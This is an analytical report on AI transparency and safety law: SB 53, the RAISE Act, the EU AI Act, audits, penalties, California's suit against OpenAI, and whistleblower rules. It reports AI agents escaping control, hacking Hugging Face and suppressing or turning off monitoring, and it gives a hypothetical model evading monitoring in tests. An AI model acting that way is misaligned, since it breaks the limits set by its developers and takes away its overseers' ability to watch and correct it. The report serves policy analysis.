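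Under both laws, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Because audits are optional, the contract between them will largely determine what the auditor may see. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years, but the guide mentions no duty to publish them. Credentialed organisations must report each year to the state agency and the legislature on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence.

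The governor's office called California's standards for independent AI audits the nation's first, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But the law firm WilmerHale, in a review of the legislative session, counts California third, after Connecticut and Virginia.

### The governor's order and the experts' report

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines in the two laws by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked state agencies and outside experts whether California should require auditors inside AI laboratories and independent verification of companies'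 frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Its four expert advisers included Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University. They proposed that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and run them throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

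Auditors would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would correct the main weakness of the Illinois law, but UA.News mentions no duty to publish the findings. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent or competent enough.

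Several other recommendations would change what developers must disclose or do:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- They would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

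The recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December. Senator Wiener predicted in February that the audit provisions missing from SB 53 could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, he mentions incident reporting and shutdown powers, not audits.

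### Evaluators by invitation

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon endorsed the idea. An embedded evaluator could learn things that an annual auditor would miss, because she could examine models that the company uses only internally and watch it make decisions.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the promises left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. A company that writes the evaluators' terms can limit what the public learns, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach.

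In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whoever is right about the dismissals, evaluators depend heavily on what staff feel free to tell them.

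The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is even weaker. In it, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but a company that ignored the suggestion would face no legal penalty. The accord could still matter if signatories publish their auditors' findings, because readers could then ask other companies why they had not done the same.

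| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays? | What may the outsider see? | Are the findings public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses anyone | Whatever the developer allows | Only a summary of the evaluators' involvement |
| Code of Practice | Developer chooses and presumably pays | Adequate access to test the model | Reports go to the AI Office; public summaries only if necessary |
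| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Yes, with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Largely a matter of contract | No apparent duty to publish |
| Experts' proposal in California | State might assign auditors; developers would pay fees | Sufficient access to models | Regulators would get unredacted findings |
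| Embedded evaluators | Developer chooses; funding was unsettled in October | Unsettled in October | No legal duty |
| White House accord | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No legal duty |

### Would audits make disclosures more reliable?

The basic argument for audits is that companies otherwise report on themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the public can't expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Companies usually have more to lose from disclosing a bad result than from publishing a vague summary, and outsiders rarely have the records to challenge what companies report. Food companies misstated the vitamin content on nutrition labels even though anyone with a laboratory could have tested the food, and a developer's unreleased model is much harder to check.

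But an auditor that depends on the company may be no more reliable. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. The Illinois ban on tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

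In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

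The experiment is good evidence for the Californian proposal to have officials assign auditors, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would work. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to retest a model's ability to deceive people. California would probably need someone to recheck a sample of audits, as well as a rule that stops companies from choosing their auditors.

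Only a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, specialise in evaluating frontier models. Mandatory annual audits could still be feasible, because there are also very few large developers. If ten companies each needed one audit a year, a handful of competent teams could do the work. Illinois gives them until 2028 to prepare, and it lets an audit firm qualify by contracting with technical experts. The shortage of evaluators is a better argument against the proposal by California's experts to test every model continuously, which would take far more staff than annual audits.

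Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the profession has no established method for auditing AI safety. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

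Without agreed standards, an auditor can still read a company's records to check whether it ran the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly, but judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder. Illinois mainly requires the easier kind of checking, so its audits can begin before the science is settled. However, auditors can do this only where the company has made specific promises.

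An audit can make people trust a company that doesn't deserve it. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. A weak AI audit could do similar damage if legislators took it as a reason not to regulate, or if a court gave it too much weight under SB 813.

This is the most serious of the three objections, because more auditors and better standards would not fully answer it. The Illinois law reduces the danger by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so readers can spot a superficial audit if the developer has not redacted too much. Regulators also need the unredacted report. With those safeguards, a mandatory audit seems better than none, since readers may also put too much trust in a company's unaudited claims.

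### An accurate report on a dangerous model

Even a perfect audit of a disclosure would not establish that the model is safe. For example, the honesty limit in xAI's first SB 53 framework allowed a model to lie in almost half of the tests. If xAI had deployed a model that only just met that limit, and had reported the score truthfully, an auditor should have confirmed that the company met its own standard.

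A lot of risk can also remain when test results are good. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its safeguards stopped all 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model. If the safeguards failed 3 percent of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent, so the company can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 percent. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 similar attempts by the public would succeed, and determined attackers might do better than the company's testers.

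An auditor of the company's disclosures could confirm the 100 attempts without commenting on any of this. Under the Illinois law, a developer with lax thresholds can pass its audit by describing them honestly and following them. The Californian experts' proposal would go further by having auditors apply the state's standards instead of the developer's own, so a model could fail even if its developer had described it accurately.

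## What happens when a developer breaks the rules?

A California court can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but only if the state's Attorney General sues. No developer seems to have paid such a fine in the law's first eleven months. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its runaway agents, but under older and much broader laws.

### Who can impose a penalty, and how large is it?

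SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations, which could matter more than the $1 million limit. If a company leaves a misleading report on its website for 100 days, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or 100.

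Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue line face no penalty under SB 53. If one of them failed to publish its basic report on a new model, the Attorney General would have to act under another law.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The DFS office can fine a large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, apparently up to $1,000 a day. At that rate, a developer that stayed off New York's public list for a year would owe up to $365,000.

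In the EU, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

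| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; DFS office for disclosure statements | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; apparently $1,000 a day for missing disclosure statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for one first violation at $20 billion in revenue | $1 million (0.005%) | $1 million (0.005%) | $600 million (3%) |

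A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes and $600 million about every 11 days.

Suppose this developer could comply with SB 53 only by delaying a new model for a month to finish the safety tests it had promised. The developer earns about $1.7 billion a month. If the new model would add just 1 percent to that, the delay would cost about $17 million, far more than the maximum fine for one violation. A company that considered only the fine and the cost of the delay would release the model before finishing the tests.

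Companies also care about their reputation with customers and the chance that legislators will pass a stricter law. An investigation takes up managers' time and can uncover other problems. These concerns probably deter the largest developers more than SB 53's penalty does, so the law's effect depends on whether anyone notices a violation and draws public attention to it.

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. SB 53 provides only for a penalty. It does not expressly allow California's Attorney General to ask a court to stop a release or order a company to rerun its tests.

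### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview with the chief executive.

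A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. So an executive who sincerely believed a model was safe would not be protected if the company's own test results made that belief unreasonable.

This exception is reasonable because scientists disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk, and an honest estimate may turn out to be badly wrong. If every wrong estimate could lead to a penalty, lawyers would advise companies not to publish any.

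The exception also makes the ban harder to enforce. Outsiders can sometimes show that a statement was false, but rarely what the company knew when it made the statement. The Attorney General needs internal messages and test records to show that, and the company may resist handing them over.

A more basic worry is that the ban rewards silence. The more a company publishes about a risk, the more statements the Attorney General can check, and a company that says nothing about the risk has made no false statement. American securities law has a similar gap. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors could not use the main rule against securities fraud to sue over a pure omission, though they could sue over a half-truth. The court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that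 he had dessert.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements presumably covers a developer that misleads the public through what it chooses to disclose. If a developer says nothing, the state has to rely on the Act's duties to publish, which a company can shrink by promising fewer assessments in its framework.

Companies that are candid about AI's dangers also risk having their warnings used against them in court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Much of the opening consists of the companies' own warnings. The nonprofits cite the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly"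 and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

SB 53's good-faith exception would not solve this problem, because the nonprofits don't accuse the companies of lying. They believe the companies' warnings and argue that the companies should stop because of them. A company lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise executives to say less. Legislators could reduce this incentive to keep quiet by requiring every large developer to publish its risk estimates.

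### The Midas Project's complaints

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the best-known accusation that a company broke SB 53. Its complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released on 5 February.

At the time, OpenAI's promises were in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and lists the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, saying this was a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It released the model without safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself would pursue aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project argued that the framework required those safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as High.

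OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work on its own for long periods. The company did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify the framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, told Fortune that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

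The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's judgment about autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had done very well on tests of long tasks. OpenAI had no direct test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect evidence.

OpenAI wrote the condition in dispute, decided what it meant, and judged whether the model met it. OpenAI could also rewrite the condition afterwards, as long as it published a justification. SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable, but a court would first have to work out what the company had promised.

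Courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. It would make sense to apply the same rule to safety frameworks, because otherwise a company benefits from its own bad drafting. But a framework is not a contract, and in a case about penalties a judge may be reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule with two reasonable readings. The Midas Project's argument seems stronger on the purpose of the framework, since a company that can't rule out a danger has reason to take the full set of precautions. OpenAI had at least an arguable defence on the wording alone.

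The Midas Project has also complained about two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. By the time Astra came out in September, the Preparedness Framework was only OpenAI's voluntary policy, so a critic who found that OpenAI had broken a promise in it also had to show that the Frontier Governance Framework contained or incorporated that promise.

The newer framework is also hard to break, because it sets no test score that would put a model in a particular risk tier. An outsider may think that OpenAI put Astra in the wrong tier, but can't point to a score that OpenAI ignored. If the framework had included such a score, as xAI's did until June, an outsider could have supported a complaint by comparing two documents.

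None of these complaints appears to have led to an SB 53 case. The Midas Project cannot bring a case itself, and the Attorney General does not have to explain why he hasn't brought one.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first lawsuit by a state over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The suit's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, but it also covers other incidents and OpenAI's public assurances about its testing.

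The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community.

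The penalty the state requests also indicates that the case does not rest directly on SB 53, as a suit for the Act's own penalty would. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because breaking almost any other law also counts as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

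Bonta had good reasons to rely on older laws rather than SB 53. Cal OES had said that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, which would have made it awkward to sue OpenAI for failing to report it. SB 53 also has no general duty to test models safely. The older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which is the state's main goal.

The Unfair Competition Law is also easier to use against misleading statements. The state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them, and good faith is not a defence. The statements don't have to concern catastrophic risk either. California's courts have applied the law to more than advertisements. In 2002, the state's Supreme Court let a case go ahead over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories.

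This weakens the protection that companies get from putting some of their promises in a voluntary policy. If a company publicly says it follows the policy but doesn't, the state can call the statement deceptive. On 16 September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents. According to Reuters, the company said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". If OpenAI later hid an incident, California could quote that statement in court.

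The smaller penalty may not lead to a smaller total, because the total depends on how a court counts violations. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 in total. If it counted each Californian who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have sometimes accepted high counts. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

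### More than 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent reaching a website it was supposed to avoid. The public has no list of the incidents, so it can't tell how serious they were.

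Even if the allegation is accurate, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents, because a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The state learned the number by investigating OpenAI after an attack that the victim had made public. An official who relied only on SB 53's incident reports might never have learned the number.

Another allegation fits the Act better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This conduct might fall under the deception clause, which doesn't require an injury. But the state would still have to show that the clause's other conditions were met, and an agent could turn off a monitor without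 deceiving anyone.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Under SB 53, whether it ignored the signs or missed them could decide a case. Managers who saw the signs and ignored them could hardly claim good faith, but if they missed them, they might have believed their own assurances, and the argument would be about whether that belief was reasonable. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which supports good faith but is an embarrassing defence for a company that had promised constant oversight.

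### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The failures Anthropic and Meta have disclosed might persuade a judge that the problem is technically difficult, but they would not make OpenAI's assurances true.

OpenAI also points out that since July it has published technical reports, including independent ones, strengthened its safeguards, and set out how it will identify agents that don't follow instructions. These steps could help it argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they are less useful against the claim that its earlier statements were misleading.

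The two sides disagree most directly about what OpenAI has disclosed. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. The company says it has briefed the Attorney General's Office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes this, citing a June intrusion into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

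No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and nobody outside the case can yet judge who is right. The dispute shows how little SB 53 helps an investigator. It gives the Attorney General no special power to demand a developer's test records, so he has to use the general subpoena powers he would use against any business. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

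The nuisance claim is less predictable. California argues that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs its social value. Californian governments used the same theory against three companies that had promoted lead paint for houses, and in 2017 an appeals court agreed that the companies had to help pay for removing it. But lead paint was already inside people's homes, and OpenAI could argue that a risk of future cyberattacks is too speculative to count as a nuisance, or that the known victims were particular organisations rather than the public.

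The public could learn more from a trial than from any document that SB 53 requires. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who studied restaurant grades, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Much of that evidence would not become public automatically, because the parties can agree to keep documents confidential until someone files them with the court. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never see that accounting. The state should make publication a condition of settling, because so much of its case is about OpenAI's secrecy.

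### The Commission's first steps

The European Commission has acted less publicly. So far, it is known only to have sent providers formal requests for information in August 2026 and to have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents.

When the Commission makes a formal request for information, it has to explain its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to the same 3 percent. California's Attorney General, by contrast, has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena. He describes OpenAI's answers as nearly useless. If OpenAI gave the Commission similar answers, the Commission could fine it for that alone.

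The Commission can then evaluate the model, demand changes or begin proceedings for a fine. Before it imposes one, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. It has not announced a fine or preliminary findings against any provider under the chapter on general-purpose models.

The European Commission's record with social media suggests that a fine could take a long time. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act, another EU law with extensive transparency duties. Two years later it fined X €120 million, partly because X had not given the public a proper archive of its advertisements or given researchers access to its data. That law allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and such a high maximum gives the Commission bargaining power but is a poor guide to what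 a company will pay.

A European dispute would also depend less on how a company had worded its own framework, because the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks. A provider that perfectly followed a lax framework of its own could still violate the Act. Following the Code of Practice helps a provider show that it complies, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Act's general wording leaves more room to argue about how much safety is enough.

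### Can citizens sue?

None of the three laws gives ordinary citizens an express right to sue a developer over a missing or misleading safety disclosure. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalty, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. In the EU, companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. Anyone else can write to the Commission but has no right to require it to act.

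Californians may have a way around this through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which private plaintiffs can sue for an injunction or their money back, but not for penalties. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private group use the law against shops accused of selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal statute banning such sales gave the group no right to sue. A plaintiff could argue by analogy that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful business practice. The developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement for the Attorney General, and the plaintiff would answer that the Act reserves only the power to seek penalties.

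Standing is the harder problem. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Someone who only faces a higher risk of catastrophe has lost neither. A customer who paid for ChatGPT because she believed OpenAI's safety claims might qualify, but she would be suing over her purchase, and people who had never used the product could not make that claim.

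Organisations have a somewhat better chance of having standing to sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits that sued the five AI companies in November may need a similar argument. Their lawsuit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks for an injunction, not damages. Even if they have standing, a court is far less likely to restrain much of an industry, as they are asking, than to order one company to publish a missing report.

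Hugging Face is in a stronger position than any of them. A person or company that suffers a special injury from a public nuisance can sue over it, and a company whose computers were hacked can also bring ordinary claims for damages.

Investors have rights that the general public lacks. Anthropic has filed a registration statement to sell shares to the public. Under federal securities law, people who buy shares in the offering can sue if the statement contained a materially false claim or left out a required material fact. They usually don't have to prove that the company knew about the error. A shareholder could therefore recover money if Anthropic understated the risk that a catastrophe posed to its business, but someone whose life was at risk could not sue over the same understatement in a safety framework.

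Europeans may be able to act through consumer organisations. The Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations enforce certain EU laws, including the AI Act, in national courts on behalf of groups of consumers. The organisation would have to show that a breach had harmed, or might harm, consumers' collective interests. Nobody seems to have tested this with the rules on general-purpose models. Most of those rules require disclosure to officials rather than the public, so a consumer group might find it hard to learn of a breach.

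Older right-to-know laws often gave citizens more power to enforce them. Under the federal law on toxic releases, anyone can give 60 days' notice and then sue a factory that fails to file its report. The Supreme Court limited this right in 1998, when it threw out a case against a steel company that had filed its overdue reports before the lawsuit began. Companies still have a reason to file as soon as someone threatens to sue.

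California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Private parties can sue over missing warnings and keep a quarter of the penalty, and they send thousands of notices of violation a year. Critics complain that some law firms have made a business of quick settlements, and that companies now put warnings on almost everything to protect themselves, so people ignore the warnings.

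A right to sue over every sentence in a safety framework could have a similar effect on AI developers, whose lawyers would remove whatever a plaintiff might quote. The danger is much smaller if people can sue only when a developer fails to publish a required document. A missing transparency report is easy to prove, and a judge can order the company to publish it without deciding how dangerous the model is. The company can also avoid the lawsuit by publishing within the notice period. Disputes about whether a report is misleading could stay with the Attorney General, who can demand the internal records needed to settle them.

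## Whom may employees tell about catastrophic risk?

Employees are often the only people who can tell that an AI company's safety report is false. SB 53 lets employees who work on severe risks warn California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and bars the company from punishing them for it. It does not protect those who go to a newspaper. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but an older labour law there protects more kinds of workers than California does. In the EU, the law sometimes protects workers who go public.

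### Who is a covered employee?

California's SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", which it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The protection applies at any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

It isn't clear how many people this includes. Under the whistleblower provisions, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security helps prevent such thefts, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. The courts may have to choose between that and a narrow reading, under which only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks, would qualify.

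Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. A company that sends written notices has to decide who gets one, so an employee who received one could use it as evidence that the company considers her covered. A notice displayed to everyone would not be evidence of that.

### What may they report, and to whom?

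A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals at least one of the following:

- a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk;
- a violation of SB 53.

An employee who reports a danger doesn't have to be right about it. The right to report a danger when nobody has broken the law is new, because California's general whistleblower law covers only violations. But the danger must fit the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who feared that a model would help someone poison 40 people would also need a violation to report.

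The Institute for Law & AI worries that this threshold will keep people silent, since nobody can estimate the harm from a new technology so exactly. Luskin (2025) objects similarly in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, noting that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, protects whistleblowers without a monetary threshold.

A company that discovers a specific danger in a model it has released generally doesn't have to tell the state until the danger causes harm. An employee may report it, but at some risk to her career. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that this puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. They have a good point, because the company has more evidence than any one employee and much less to lose.

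SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes her information to:

- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The Act doesn't define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Cal OES is also missing from the list, although it receives the companies' incident reports. Employees can report a violation of law to Cal OES under California's general whistleblower law, but a covered employee who warns it about a danger that breaks no law has no clear protection.

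SB 53's list of people to whom employees may report risks does not include journalists or the public, even when the danger is imminent. It also omits outside evaluators, although contacts with them were at issue in OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October. SB 53 therefore does not expressly protect an employee who tells an evaluator that her company's published summary is false.

A covered employee can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 1101*, requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. This is a limited exception to the Institute for Law & AI's criticism that the channels outside the company have no confidentiality requirement. The Attorney General can sue if the call reveals a violation of SB 53 by a large developer, but the institute finds no clear mandate for him to intervene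 if it reveals only a dangerous model.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it.

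The quarterly rule may matter most, because managers might otherwise keep bad news from the board. It could also affect a later court case, because a company will struggle to claim good faith if it repeats a statement after its directors have read that the statement is false.

The Act lets companies choose who runs the channel, so a company could pick its in-house lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company and not to the whistleblower. The Act also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report, which would be easy if only six people had seen the test result in question.

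The Institute for Law & AI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reports a suspicion based on weak evidence could therefore lose her job if the company identifies her. Protecting every good-faith report made through the channel would fix this with little downside, since the information stays inside the company.

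### How does an employee prove retaliation?

Suppose a safety researcher reports her company's false summary to the Attorney General in March, and the company fires her in May, citing poor work. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Several years of bad performance reviews might be enough, but a single bad review from April, after she made her report, probably wouldn't be.

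The same rule applies under California's general whistleblower law, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), summarised in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). A paint salesman claimed that he had lost his job for reporting his manager's order to spoil slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour. Some courts had been using a test that would have required him to prove that the company's stated reason for dismissing him was a pretext.

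A researcher can also ask for a temporary court order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force even if the company appeals.

The financial remedies are less certain. SB 53 lets a court make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees, but Luskin notes that it does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The employee might get these through an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal. Companies can still require employees to take disputes to private arbitration, which would usually keep the evidence out of public view.

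Under the general whistleblower law, an employer may have to pay the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every 16 seconds. SB 53's $1 million penalty does not apply to retaliation.

### Three people learn that a summary is false

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco releases a new model and states in its transparency report that the model never evaded monitoring in tests, when it did so in a fifth of the trials. The company has violated SB 53 unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A safety researcher, a sales engineer and a contract evaluator all find out that the statement is false.

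The researcher ran the tests and is clearly a covered employee. She can report to any of the four recipients on SB 53's list, and she can use the anonymous channel. Because the false summary breaks the law, she can also report it to any other government agency under the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

The sales engineer, who explains the model to business customers, saw the real results in an internal chat. He is probably not a covered employee, so he depends on section 1102.5, which protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that his information reveals a violation of law. According to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), he may tell:

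- any government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over him;
- another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation;
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

He may also refuse to take part in illegal activity, so he could decline to repeat the false claim to customers. If his wife works at the same company, the company is not allowed to punish her for what he did. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for leaving out relatives, but section 1102.5 partly fills that gap.

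He is still in a weaker position than the researcher. If the summary had been accurate but alarming, section 1102.5 would not have protected him for raising the alarm, because there would have been no violation. The institute believes the law would protect him if he reported a violation through the company's anonymous channel, but the company doesn't have to give him access to it.

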